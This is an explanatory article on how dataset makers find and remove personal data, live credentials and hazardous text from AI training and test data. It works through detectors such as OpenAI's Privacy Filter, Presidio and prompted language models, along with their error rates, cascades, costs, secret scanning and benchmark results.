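# Filtering private and security-sensitive records out of AI datasets with language models

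## What counts as a sensitive record and why datasets are filtered

Developers train language models on very large collections of text and test them on others. Both usually contain material that nobody meant to include, such as home addresses, working passwords or instructions for dangerous laboratory work. Filtering means finding that material and removing or altering it before anyone publishes the dataset or trains a model on it. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) reports that in the past, most makers of training datasets ignored personal information. Those who did filter it tended to use regular expressions (fixed patterns for strings such as phone numbers), because running a model over trillions of words cost too much. Language models now do a growing part of the work, often with people checking the result.

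### What the datasets contain

Much training text comes from web crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk, including pages that contain personal documents such as résumés. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. Its curators drew it from the archives of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that crawls the web. They warned that it very probably held sensitive data and supplied a tool that blurs faces. The auditors still found credit card and passport numbers, and they estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show résumés.

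Passwords and access keys reach the web through careless programming. A developer who writes a key directly into a page's HTML or JavaScript sends it to every browser and crawler that loads the page. For *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (2025), Joe Leon of the security company Truffle Security scanned one month's Common Crawl archive of 2.67 billion pages and found 11,908 distinct credentials that still worked. Nearly 1,500 of them were keys for Mailchimp, an email-marketing service. Developers also write keys into source code, another common type of training data.

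Chats contain whatever users type. Logs of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out a job) contain more. As *AgentLogs* (2026) explains, a coding agent's log records the files it read and the commands it ran. A password in a settings file can therefore enter the log even if no user typed it. The largest public collections already contain millions of such steps. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) includes 2 million tool calls from almost 18,000 sessions, collected from developers who had agreed to public logging. TraceLab, another collection of coding-agent logs, was released without any prompts, tool inputs or agent output, a precaution that also removed most of what a researcher would want to read.

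Workplace files are a newer source. In November 2026 a US bankruptcy judge approved the $10 million sale of the defunct Spirit Airlines' internal data to Google, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*. Google plans to train AI models on the data. The sale covers about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026). After the flight attendants' union sued, Google agreed to leave out medical, drug-testing and disciplinary records, to strip identifying details from the rest, and to let an independent assessor review the outcome.

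Hazardous knowledge enters datasets differently, because curators deliberately collect technical text. A collection with many microbiology papers and security manuals will include some passages that would help an attacker. Most of these passages come from lawful publications and contain no personal information, and they can't be recognized by their format, as card numbers can.

### Two harms

Anyone who downloads a published dataset can read its records, such as a person's address, directly from the file. Training a model on the dataset creates a second risk, because the model may reproduce passages from it. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) states that nobody can currently guarantee that a model won't reproduce sensitive text from its training set. Hazardous knowledge can cause harm even if the model never repeats it word for word, because the model can apply what it learned to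 a user's request.

For evaluation data, the main worry is direct exposure. Developers do not normally train on their own tests, but they share them with contractors and outside evaluators and often publish them. For training data, a model trained on the data can always leak it, and publishing the corpus adds the risk of direct exposure. These categories overlap because published tests can end up in a later training crawl, and data collected for one purpose is soon used for another. Within months of SWE-chat's first release in April 2026, other researchers had turned its sessions into benchmark tasks.

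The damage from a leak depends partly on whether the owner can revoke what leaked, which is possible for a key but not for a birth date or a diagnosis. Truffle Security worked with service providers to revoke several thousand of the keys it had found.

A publisher also cannot recall a dataset once people have downloaded it. Users had downloaded CommonPool and its sister datasets 2.2 million times when Hong and colleagues wrote. They also describe how a similar dataset, LAION-5B, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. A cleaned version followed in August 2024. By then the makers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen had trained image generators on parts of the original, and withdrawing it changed neither those models nor the copies other people had saved. When one person found their medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their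 removal, a member of the project answered that the website hosting the images was responsible. Google, as a single buyer, could promise a court that it would not try to re-identify Spirit's staff, but people who download a dataset anonymously make no such promise.

### Terms, and the trouble with context

Suppose a test task asks an agent to repair a dental clinic's booking system. The clinic and everything in it are invented.

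| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record | One unit of a dataset that a filter judges, such as a document, a conversation or a file | The booking server's log file |
| Task | One test item or training problem, which may bundle many records | "Repair the booking form", with its instructions, source files, log and reference answer |
| Span | A stretch of characters inside a record | The name "Marta Olin" in line 212 of the log |
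| Personal data | Information about a person whom someone can identify, directly or by combining details | "Marta Olin missed two appointments" |
| Direct identifier | A detail that points to one person by itself | "Marta Olin, 14 Quay Street, Easthaven" |
| Indirect identifier | A detail that many people share but that can single someone out in combination | "Retired harbour pilot" |
| Secret | A credential that grants access | The database password in the settings file |
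| Hazardous knowledge | Technical content that could help someone cause serious harm | Working code that takes over the clinic's X-ray machine |

The definition of personal data follows the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person." The word "identifiable" makes the category broad, and the law sets strict tests for when data stops being identifiable.

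Under any of these definitions, a filter needs context to decide whether a string is sensitive. For example, the address 12 Mill Lane might appear on a council's website as the office of the local registrar, which the public needs to find. It might also appear in a chat where a woman mentions that she has left her husband and now lives in the flat above that office. Only the chat record is sensitive, although the address is the same in both. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines the detector's address label to cover only addresses associated with a private person.

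API keys, the strings that programs use to identify themselves to online services, raise the same difficulty. A programming tutorial may print a sample key that opens nothing, while a string in the same format, copied from a company's live settings, may open its customer database. de Bourcy and colleagues exclude sample keys from their "secret" label, though they list the wrongful masking of sample credentials among the model's known errors. Leon used a more direct test that has no equivalent for addresses, trying each candidate on the service it belonged to and counting only those that worked. Far more strings merely resembled secrets.

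The fact that a record was already public does not settle whether it is sensitive. Hong and colleagues draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting where people shared it. A detail on an old personal web page may be open to everyone but very hard to find, and it loses that protection once someone gathers billions of pages into one searchable file.

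### The pipeline

Filtering starts with a written policy that defines which records count as sensitive and how to treat doubtful ones. Part of that policy may come from law. For instance, Japan's privacy act sets stricter rules for "special care-required" attributes, and *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dataset and a detection pipeline for only those attributes. A detector then flags whole records, or spans within them, that fall under the policy.

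Once an item is flagged, the dataset's maker can delete the record, mask the span, replace it with an invented value or send it to a person for review. The French government's chatbot-comparison site, compar:IA, deletes whole records. A language model checks each conversation before publication, and the maintainers drop any conversation in which it detects personal data, along with the users' votes on it. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that this removes about 5% of conversations. Baumann and colleagues wanted to keep their sessions, so they removed only the sensitive spans, using one tool for personal data such as names and phone numbers and another for credentials. According to their ethics statement, they applied the personal-data step to user prompts and assistant responses. Session logs also contain the output of the agent's tools, where a customer's name from a data file would appear.

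Next the maker measures the filter, usually by having people label a sample by hand and comparing their labels with its output. The next step is review, which for a test set can mean task-level review, in which a person examines each whole task before its release or use. The maker publishes the data or starts training only after this review. In practice the steps repeat, because the process starts again when a reviewer finds a kind of leak that the policy overlooked. Some checking continues after release. For example, compar:IA offers a public form for reporting conversations that the filter wrongly let through, and its maintainers remove them by hand, though they can do so only in their own copy of the data.

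### Counting the errors

Filtering a record has four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a sensitive record that the filter flags, and a false positive (FP) is a harmless record that it flags. A true negative (TN) is a harmless record that it does not flag. A false negative (FN) is a sensitive record that it does not flag, so the record leaks into the filtered dataset.

Take ten records, four of them sensitive. The filter flags five, of which three are sensitive and two harmless. It leaves five, of which one is sensitive and four harmless. So TP = 3, FP = 2, FN = 1 and TN = 4, and the usual measures follow:

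- Recall, the share of sensitive records that the filter flags, is TP/(TP + FN) = 3/4 = 0.75.
- Precision, the share of flagged records that are sensitive, is TP/(TP + FP) = 3/5 = 0.60.
- F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall) = 0.90/1.35 ≈ 0.67.

None of these formulas include true negatives, so having many harmless pages cannot inflate the results. A filter that flagged all ten records would have perfect recall but leave nothing in the dataset. Most filters therefore flag only items that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision.

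F1 doesn't distinguish between missing sensitive records and removing harmless ones, a difference that matters for privacy. A filter with precision 0.60 and recall 0.75 has an F1 of 0.67, and so does one with precision 0.75 and recall 0.60, although the second misses more sensitive records. A false positive deprives the dataset's maker of a useful record, while a false negative leaves the person in the record exposed. Partly for this reason, some developers also report F2, a variant that gives recall more weight. De Bourcy and colleagues used both scores to tune their detector.

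Even a filter with high recall can miss many sensitive records in a very large dataset. The face detector used to blur images in CommonPool had a recall of about 91% in a comparison by the dataset's curators, but Hong and colleagues estimated that the blurring tool had missed at least 100 million real faces.

### One developer's account

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a fair picture of current practice at a large developer. Beam is an open-weight model. Anyone can download its trained parameters, so Reflection AI cannot recall it, just as LAION could not recall its dataset. The web part of its training data began as 245 billion raw pages, and removing exact duplicates left 97 billion documents. Code and English web text each make up a little over a third of the final mixture, and scientific and technical text makes up roughly a quarter. Including other languages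 raises the web share to two fifths.

The company describes its safety filtering of this corpus in a single paragraph. It removed duplicate and near-duplicate passages because repetition makes memorisation more likely. Automated filters then detected, removed or redacted other content, including sexual material and kinds of personal data that training did not need. The company also scrubbed sensitive personal information from all the pretraining data. It leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work, a notable gap given how much technical text the corpus contains.

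That paragraph names no detector and gives no precision or recall for the scrubbing, so readers can't judge from it how many people's details got through. Elsewhere in the same report, Reflection AI does publish such figures for the filters that clean up its scanned documents. Its blank-page detector, for example, has a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 96.5%.

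## How a language-model filter detects personal data

Reflection AI did not name the detector behind its scrubbing, and detectors differ widely in what they can catch. One sentence from the invented dental clinic's booking log is enough to show how:

> Marta Olin of Easthaven asked us to ring 555-0142 about invoice 555-0199.

A good filter flags names and phone numbers but not invoice numbers. Whether it should also flag towns depends on the filtering policy.

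### Patterns and name recognizers

A regular expression for local phone numbers might look for three digits, a hyphen and four more digits. It finds 555-0142 almost instantly, but it also matches an invoice number in the same format, and it can't find the name Marta Olin, because names have no fixed format. Engineers can narrow a pattern by requiring context. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) replaced a date only when it followed "DOB" or "Date of birth", so that years of employment stayed in the text. They also searched each text for the name of the person whose file the system was handling. That search would miss Marta Olin's name if it appeared in her sister's file.

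A named-entity recognizer is a model that marks the names of people, places and organizations in running text. In the clinic's sentence, it would mark "Marta Olin" as a person and "Easthaven" as a place. Many recognizers label every token (a word or a piece of one), while others score whole candidate spans, as *Meddies-PII* (2026) explains. Recognizers do not distinguish private people from public ones, so they would also mark Marie Curie.

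Presidio, an open-source toolkit originally developed by Microsoft, combines a name recognizer with patterns, checksums and lists of context words. Small differences in typing can cause errors. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs some of its failures on tutoring chats, where it caught "hey Olivia" but missed "hey olivia". The tutoring platform's customized version had also redacted part of a long division as a driver's license number.

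### Privacy Filter: a language model turned classifier

An ordinary language model is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each token from the tokens before it. That is awkward for detection, because the clue may come afterwards, as in "555-0142 is Marta's home number". For OpenAI's Privacy Filter, de Bourcy and colleagues started from such a model, a smaller relative of the company's open-weight gpt-oss models, and converted it:

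1. They removed the output layer, which scored every possible next token, and put in one that scores privacy labels.
2. They changed the attention mask, the rule that fixes which other tokens can influence a given token, so that context on both sides counts.
3. They trained the converted model on text with labeled spans.

The filter labels a whole text in one pass, rather than generating an answer token by token as a chatbot does. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for each token, because each layer sends a token through 4 of its 128 "expert" subnetworks. It detects eight categories of personal data.

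| Label | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| private_person | Names of private people, including usernames that reveal who they are |
| private_address | Places tied to a private person, such as a home address |
| private_email | Personal email addresses, and others that reveal who their owner is |
| private_phone | Private people's phone numbers |
| private_url | Web and IP addresses that are not for the general public, or that point to a private individual |
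| private_date | Birth dates, and other dates or times that give away who someone is |
| account_number | A card number, bank account number or other account identifier |
| secret | A password, API key or other credential |

By these definitions, the filter should flag Marta Olin and her phone number. It should also flag Easthaven as a place tied to her, because de Bourcy and colleagues counted cities as private addresses when they tested the model. It might flag the invoice number too, since the masked version of the sample email that OpenAI published with the model hides a project file number as an account number. That version also hides the date of a product launch as a private date, although the date identifies nobody.

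The model has to identify each span's category and mark where the span starts and ends. Each category therefore has four versions: B for the first token of a span, I for a token inside it, E for the last token and S for a span of one token. Eight categories times four versions, plus O for background text, makes 33 classes. The model should label "Marta Olin" as B-private_person followed by E-private_person.

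Privacy Filter accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once, enough for a long agent log, but within a layer each token can draw only on the 128 tokens to either side (a window of 257, counting the token itself). Information can travel further by passing from one layer to the next. If all eight layers use the same window, it can travel at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens in each direction, so a clue at the top of a long log cannot affect the label of a number at the bottom. De Bourcy and colleagues found that recall falls as the distance grows between an account number and the sentence that explains it. They suspect that training included too few such cases, but the narrow window would have the same effect.

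### From scores to spans

The model gives every token 33 scores. Choosing the highest-scoring label for each token separately can produce an invalid sequence, such as a span that begins and never ends. Privacy Filter instead uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the highest-scoring label sequence that obeys the rules. An I or E label of the same category must follow every B or I label. Only O or the start of a new span can follow O, E or S.

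Take the text "Marta Olin rang", with one category, one token per word and invented scores:

| Token | O | B | I | E | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marta | 1.0 | **2.0** | −2.0 | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| Olin | **2.0** | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| rang | **4.0** | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |

Choosing the highest-scoring label for each word separately gives B–O–O, which breaks the rules because the span that begins at "Marta" never ends. Viterbi works from left to right and keeps only the highest-scoring legal path ending in each label. At "Olin", the best path ending in E is B–E, with 2.0 + 1.8 = 3.8, and the best path ending in O is S–O, with 1.5 + 2.0 = 3.5. Adding 4.0 for the O at "rang" gives 7.8 and 7.5, so the filter chooses B–E–O and masks the whole name, even though O scored higher than E for "Olin" alone. With 33 classes, the algorithm compares at most 33 × 33 transitions per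 token, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

The decoder can also add a bias to a path's score at each transition. Software Mansion's *Interface*, a documentation page for software that runs the model, lists six of these biases, all zero by default.

| Transition | Effect of a positive bias |
| --- | --- |
| Background to background | The filter masks less |
| Background to the start of a span | The filter opens more spans |
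| Start or inside of a span to inside | Spans get longer |
| Start or inside of a span to its end | Spans get shorter |
| End of a span to background | Ordinary text follows a span more often |
| End of a span to the start of another | Spans follow each other more often |

If a user sets the background-to-background bias to +1, B–E–O stays at 7.8 because it contains no such transition. S–O–O contains one and rises from 7.5 to 8.5, while O–O–O contains two and rises from 7.0 to 9.0. O–O–O now wins, so the filter masks nothing and Marta Olin's name stays in the dataset, although the model's own scores have not changed. Users also need to check the sign of each bias, because Software Mansion's advice contradicts its own rule. It recommends a negative background-to-start value for higher recall, but under that rule a negative value discourages the transition and would lower recall.

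### Label names as input, and where to set the threshold

Privacy Filter's categories are fixed, so a dataset maker who wants to hide street addresses but keep towns has to train it further. *GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) describes a model that takes the labels as part of its input. The user supplies the text and a list of labels, such as "person", "phone_number" and "city", and can add a short description of each. The model returns matching spans with confidence scores. It should flag the town of Easthaven only if "city" is on the list.

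Zaratiana and colleagues trained the model on 42 labels, which may overlap. For example, a private web address that contains an access token can carry one label for the whole address and another for the token, so the user can mask only the token. Users can also choose their own labels, but Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) found in *RedactionBench* that models of this family did best with labels from their training, so an improvised label like "invoice_number" may work less well. Longer lists of labels also take more computation, because the popular versions process the labels again with every text.

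Most detectors use a threshold on the confidence score instead of Privacy Filter's six biases. Zaratiana and colleagues use 0.5 in their example code, and Yashwant and colleagues ran Presidio at 0.4. The same score can mean different things in different models, so Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, set thresholds by running each detector on 100,000 real chatbot conversations. For every category, they chose the lowest threshold at which the detector wrongly flagged no more than 0.1% of conversations. This gave the detectors comparable operating points, meaning chosen balances between misses and false alarms. These thresholds suit chatbot conversations, and someone filtering court records would have to set them again.

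### Who labels the training data

All these classifiers learn from text with marked spans. Real examples are hard to share because they are sensitive, and marking them by hand is slow, so larger language models now write or label much of the training text. Where public data lacked labels, de Bourcy and colleagues had a model of the GPT-5 family annotate it using each combination of two output formats and two levels of reasoning effort. Zaratiana and colleagues had a large model write and label all 4,910 of their examples, and no human annotator validated them.

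Hsu and Berlin wrote a detailed definition for each of 12 kinds of identifier and had GPT-5 Mini relabel 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets. Their definition of a card number includes the last four digits if they are described as part of a card number, but excludes a full 16-digit number described as an order number.

Relabeling two test sets showed how an error in training data carries over to a detector. Nemotron-PII, a synthetic dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, labels a web address as a URL but does not separately label an IP address inside it. Nvidia's own detector, trained on that dataset, found 99.5% of the IP addresses in the test set under the old labels, but only 72.1% under the new labels, which count those inside URLs. The original test could not reveal the gap because it had the same omission as the training data.

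GPT-5 Mini made mistakes too. Hsu and Berlin had two other models check a sample of the existing labels that GPT-5 Mini had removed from a different dataset. The two models agreed with only about 70% of the removals. One removed label had marked a number in the format of a Swiss social security number, in a sentence that gave no other clue to what the number was. A detector trained on the resulting labels will learn to miss such numbers.

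### Prompting a general model with a policy

A general-purpose language model can detect personal data without new training. The user gives it the text and a written policy and asks it to find whatever the policy covers.

Whether a borderline case counts as personal data depends on the policy's wording. The policy in *propella-1* (2026), a paper on annotating documents for training datasets, covers the names of private individuals, contact details, identity numbers and medical information about identifiable people, but exempts public figures. Under that policy, the clinic's sentence contains personal data because of the name and the phone number. The prompt in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) also lists cities, dates and durations, even when they do not single anyone out, so under that prompt Easthaven counts too.

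People also disagree about whether to redact items whose sensitivity depends on context. In a study by Brynjólfsson and colleagues, 85 participants redacted clearly sensitive items 89% of the time but context-dependent ones only 48% of the time. If the policy doesn't specify how to handle these items, the outcome depends on patterns the model learned in training.

Krčo and colleagues tested two published anonymization prompts with GPT-4.1 on texts that stated personal details plainly. An attacking model could still identify 26% of the people after redaction with Anthropic's prompt, compared with 45% after redaction with a prompt called Rescriber. The two prompts did about equally well with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so an advantage on one model may not carry over to another. Testing can also improve a prompt's wording. Zhou and colleagues had three researchers mark a model's wrong answers,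 then revised the prompt until at least 95% of the marked problems were gone.

The output format matters because software has to turn the model's answer back into positions in the text. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) asked GPT-4o for a list of exact strings and then searched the text for each one. If the text contains "555-0142" and the model returns "5550142", the search finds nothing and the number stays in the text. GPT-4o caught more personal data in medical texts than Privacy Filter, but it scored lower on highly structured text, where Uppala suspects it got span boundaries wrong. Brynjólfsson and colleagues got better results by giving the model the document as a file to edit and recording its edits.

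Sometimes a model's answer doesn't follow the required format. Rei Minamoto and colleagues, who built the Japanese dataset that *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* describes, counted a text as not sensitive when a small model gave a malformed answer, so they could miss sensitive text because of a formatting error. The large model gave malformed answers less often, and they labeled those cases by hand.

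Asking more than once can help, depending on how the votes count. Suppose a model flags a certain kind of sensitive record 80% of the time and its errors are independent from one try to the next. Three tries then give:

- 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2% recall if one vote is enough to flag the record
- 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% if two votes are needed
- 0.8³ = 51.2% if all three must agree

Requiring fewer votes also produces more false alarms. The errors of a single model are rarely independent. A model that does not recognize Swiss social security numbers, for example, will probably miss them on every try.

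Votes from different models have more varied errors, but requiring the models to agree still lowers recall. Minamoto and colleagues kept only texts that two small models, Swallow and Gemma, both classified as sensitive. Swallow alone flagged 9,220 texts with a precision of 32%, or about 2,950 correct finds. Both models flagged 2,373 texts with a precision of 55%, or about 1,300 correct finds. These figures are rough because each precision rests on a manual check of 100 texts, but they suggest that requiring agreement discarded more than half of the sensitive texts Swallow had correctly flagged.

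The effect of a record's length depends on whether the dataset's maker deletes flagged records or masks the sensitive spans in them. If the maker deletes whole records, one detection is enough, so the filter rarely misses a long record full of names. However, a long harmless record is more likely to be flagged by mistake. If the maker masks spans, the filter has to find every sensitive span, which is harder when there are many. With 98% recall per span and independent errors, it finds all 50 sensitive spans in a record only 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of the time.

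Splitting a long record into manageable pieces can separate a detail from the text that explains it. Zhou and colleagues therefore showed their model at least three messages on either side of the one it was judging. This helps when the previous message explains a phone number, but not when the explanation came an hour earlier.

### Cascades

Running a large model over every record takes a lot of compute. According to Minamoto and colleagues, language-model filtering was applied only to parts of Dolma 3, a recent training corpus, such as PDF documents. A cascade uses compute more efficiently by having a smaller detector decide the easy cases and send only the doubtful ones to the large model.

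Imagine a million records, of which 1,000 are sensitive:

| Decision by the cheap detector | Records | Sensitive records among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep | 950,000 | 100 |
| Flag | 10,000 | 600 |
| Send to the expensive model | 40,000 | 300 |

The second model reads only 4% of the records. If it catches 90% of the 300 sensitive ones it receives, the cascade finds 600 + 270 = 870 of the 1,000. Even a perfect second model could not raise the total above 900, because the first detector keeps the other 100 sensitive records without passing them on. The maker can lower the first detector's threshold to catch more of them, but the second model then has to read more records.

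Misses compound in a cascade where each stage passes on only the records it flags. If three stages catch 95%, 80% and 95% of the sensitive records that reach them, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 72% of all sensitive records.

Minamoto and colleagues used a cascade of this sort. They started with 2.61 million Japanese web texts, and a name recognizer found names in 1.06 million of them. The agreement rule for the two small models reduced these to 2,373. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then classified 1,216 of those as sensitive, and people corrected its malformed answers. The name recognizer would have excluded a text that described someone's illness but identified the person only by address.

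The team wanted training examples for a fast classifier that could handle a corpus of 184 million texts, so the lost recall did not directly leave sensitive texts in a finished dataset. But the team drew its harmless examples from texts that both small models had cleared, so any sensitive text that both had missed could enter the training data labeled as harmless.

Hsu and Berlin built a cascade into a single small model. One part predicts which kinds of identifier appear anywhere in the text, and another marks the spans. The model discards any span whose category the first part did not detect. This removes many lookalikes, such as an order number formatted like a card number, and lets the span marker run at a lower threshold. The first part still limits recall, because if it misses a passport number, the model discards that span even when the span marker has found it.

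### Speed, cost and exposure

Yashwant and colleagues measured how much computation each step beyond regular expressions adds. They generated 100 short résumés containing 900 personal details and ran four designs on an ordinary processor. Regular expressions caught 88.9% of the details. They missed all 100 names of references, the people who vouch for an applicant, because those names weren't known in advance and had no fixed format. Presidio caught everything, as did two hybrids that used a model for names and patterns for the rest. The faster hybrid called Presidio's underlying name recognizer directly.

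Yashwant and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect scores are weak evidence of performance on other text, since every résumé had the same layout and the references shared five names. The designs with a model also needed a list of exceptions to avoid masking the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. The timings are more informative. Hsu and Berlin timed larger detectors on chatbot conversations, using a graphics processor.

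| Detector | Median time per text | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular expressions | 0.20 ms | Yashwant and colleagues |
| Fast hybrid | 13.48 ms | Same |
| Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 30.23 ms | Same |
| Presidio | 37.59 ms | Same |
| Hsu and Berlin's detector | 19.9 ms | Hsu and Berlin |
| GLiNER2-PII | 26.6 ms | Same |
| Nvidia's GLiNER detector | 76.5 ms | Same |
| Privacy Filter | 173.9 ms | Same |

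Times are comparable only within the same test. OpenAI designed Privacy Filter for high volumes, but it was the slowest in its group, at about six texts per second.

A prompted general model is far slower than any of these. Yashwant and colleagues report a median of 9,120 milliseconds per language-model call in a typical workload. At that rate, a million calls made one after another would take 106 days, compared with less than four hours for the fast hybrid. Running calls in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the computing bill. However, Krčo and colleagues found that prompted models better balanced removing identifying details with leaving the rest of the text intact.

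Sending records to an outside service creates a privacy risk, because the service receives the data that the filter is meant to remove. Yashwant and colleagues point out that copies of a prompt also remain in application logs and debugging traces. Each copy needs to be protected and eventually deleted.

A cascade can make this worse if its last stage runs elsewhere, because the records sent there are more likely to be sensitive. In the example above, 1 record in 1,000 is sensitive overall, compared with 1 in 133 of the doubtful records that the first detector passes to the last model.

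The simplest remedy is to run the detector on the dataset maker's own machines. Privacy Filter is small enough for a laptop, and *PRvL* (2025) proposes larger language models for redaction that organizations can host themselves. Another option is to clean the text locally before sending it to an outside model. *CAMP* (2026) describes PAPILLON, a system that does this for chatbot queries and reduced the leakage of personal data from 100% to 7.5%. But a filter that depends on the outside model to find the hardest cases would still send some of them out.

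Local processing also leaves some legal questions unresolved. Japanese law generally requires a person's consent before anyone acquires sensitive information about them, such as their medical history. Minamoto and colleagues could collect such records to train their classifier because the law exempts academic research, but a company building the same filter might not qualify for the exemption.

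## Finding passwords, keys and other secrets in code and logs

Most readers recognize a name or a street address at once. A secret may be an arbitrary string that resembles the harmless strings around it. The dental clinic's settings file could contain these four lines, in which Zpay is an invented payment company:

```
db_password = "rosebud7"
payment_key = "zpay_q7Rk2vXz9LpT4wNb"
last_commit = "9f2c41d07be85a36c0d4e7f1a2b93c5586de0174"
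sample_key  = "zpay_XXXXXXXXXXXXXXXX"
```

Only the first two are secrets. The third is a hash, a string computed from data, which identifies a version of the code and doesn't give access to anything. The fourth is a placeholder copied from Zpay's instructions. Secrets also differ from personal data because someone can often check whether a secret works, for example by trying a key on the service that issued it.

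### Patterns, entropy and surrounding code

Many vendors start their keys with a fixed prefix. Radware's *The New .env*, a study of leaked credentials in instruction files for AI agents, found Google keys, which begin with "AIza", and Nvidia keys, which begin with "nvapi-". A pattern for "zpay_" followed by 16 letters or digits finds the clinic's payment key. It also flags the placeholder, and it misses the database password, because people can choose passwords in any format.

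A scanner can pass its own tests and still miss secrets. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on a recorder for AI agents, withdrew an earlier recall of 1.00 because the original test had never run the redaction. The new test planted 14 credentials in each sample, one for every format the scanner supports, among harmless decoys such as a commit hash. The results led the developers to fix three rules. But a test built only from supported formats cannot show which formats the scanner lacks. A later paper on the same recorder, *NovaFabric* (2026), lists passwords, some private keys and database connection strings among the secrets the scanner misses.

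Entropy measures how evenly a string spreads over different characters, which gives a rough idea of how random it looks. The formula is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i. Compare the first two values in the settings file:

- "rosebud7" has eight different characters, each with a share of 1/8, so H = 8 × 1/8 × 3 = 3 bits per character.
- "q7Rk2vXz9LpT4wNb" has 16 different characters, each with a share of 1/16, so H = 16 × 1/16 × 4 = 4 bits per character.

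A threshold of 3.5 bits would catch the key, but also the harmless commit hash, which scores 3.97. It would miss every eight-character password, however random, because a string of that length cannot score above 3. Entropy is more useful for rejecting placeholders, such as a row of X's, which scores zero.

A detector can also look at the surrounding code, such as a variable called "password" or a header that carries a login token. This finds "rosebud7" and ignores the commit hash, but it works only if the secret appears where the rules expect it. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a cloud key that appeared when a debugging command listed the running programs. The key was a fallback value inside shell syntax, where a scanner looking for a plain "api_key=" would miss it.

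| Value | Vendor pattern | Entropy above 3.5 | Variable name | Correct decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database password | Keep | Keep | Flag | Flag |
| Payment key | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Commit hash | Keep | Flag | Keep | Keep |
| Sample key | Flag | Keep | Flag | Keep |

A combination of methods gets all four right, though no single method does. It flags any string that matches the pattern or has a variable name suggesting a secret, then removes the flag from strings with almost no entropy. It would still wrongly flag a random-looking sample key in a tutorial.

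### Privacy Filter on CredData

A language model can, in principle, tell a tutorial from a company's live settings. De Bourcy and colleagues trained Privacy Filter partly to separate real secrets from fake ones in software. In their tests on invented sentences, the model caught 36% of secrets that stood alone, 42% when an explanation followed and 71% when the explanation came first. According to the model card, it can miss keys in unfamiliar formats and flag hashes by mistake.

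They also tested the model on CredData, a collection of program code containing strings that look like credentials. Token-level precision was 0.747 and recall was 0.965, for an F1 of 0.842. The model found nearly all the tokens labeled as secret, but about a quarter of the tokens it flagged did not have that label.

When only exact spans counted, F1 fell to 0.617. De Bourcy and colleagues attribute this to spans that the model found in part but whose boundaries differed from the label. Small errors can produce such a gap. If a model finds 100 keys of 20 tokens each but leaves off one token in 40 of them, its token recall is 1,960/2,000 = 98%, but only 60 of the 100 spans match exactly. For a filter, whether a span is too long or too short matters more than whether it is exact. Masking an extra quotation mark is harmless, but leaving half a password visible exposes part of the secret. For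 spans, the model card gives only F1, which does not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

The labels also limit what the recall figure means. CredData labels each candidate credential as true, false or unknown, and De Bourcy and colleagues kept only the labels for true credentials. Some of the unknown strings may be working credentials, but missing them does not lower the recall. If those strings stayed in the text as background, as the card implies but does not state, correctly flagging one would have counted as a false alarm.

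A filter most needs judgment when it is unknown whether a string is a real secret. Suppose a filter finds 965 of 1,000 confirmed secrets, a recall of 96.5%, but only 60 of another 100 real secrets among the unknown strings. Its true recall is then 1,025/1,100, or 93%.

### RedactionBench on code, files, logs and terminals

CredData covers only code. Brynjólfsson and colleagues built RedactionBench from 200 documents, 85 of which are code, machine-readable files, logs or terminal sessions. They distinguished items that a redactor must always remove, such as API keys, from items whose removal depends on context. The R-Score adds up the fraction of each mandatory item that a model redacts, then divides the total by the number of mandatory items plus penalties, mainly for redacting harmless text. For example, if a log contains four keys and a model redacts three fully and half of the fourth,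 but also redacts part of a harmless timestamp, the timestamp adds a penalty of 1 and the score is 3.5/(4 + 1) = 0.70.

| Model | Prose and forms | Code | Files | Logs | Terminal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Gretel's GLiNER detector | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

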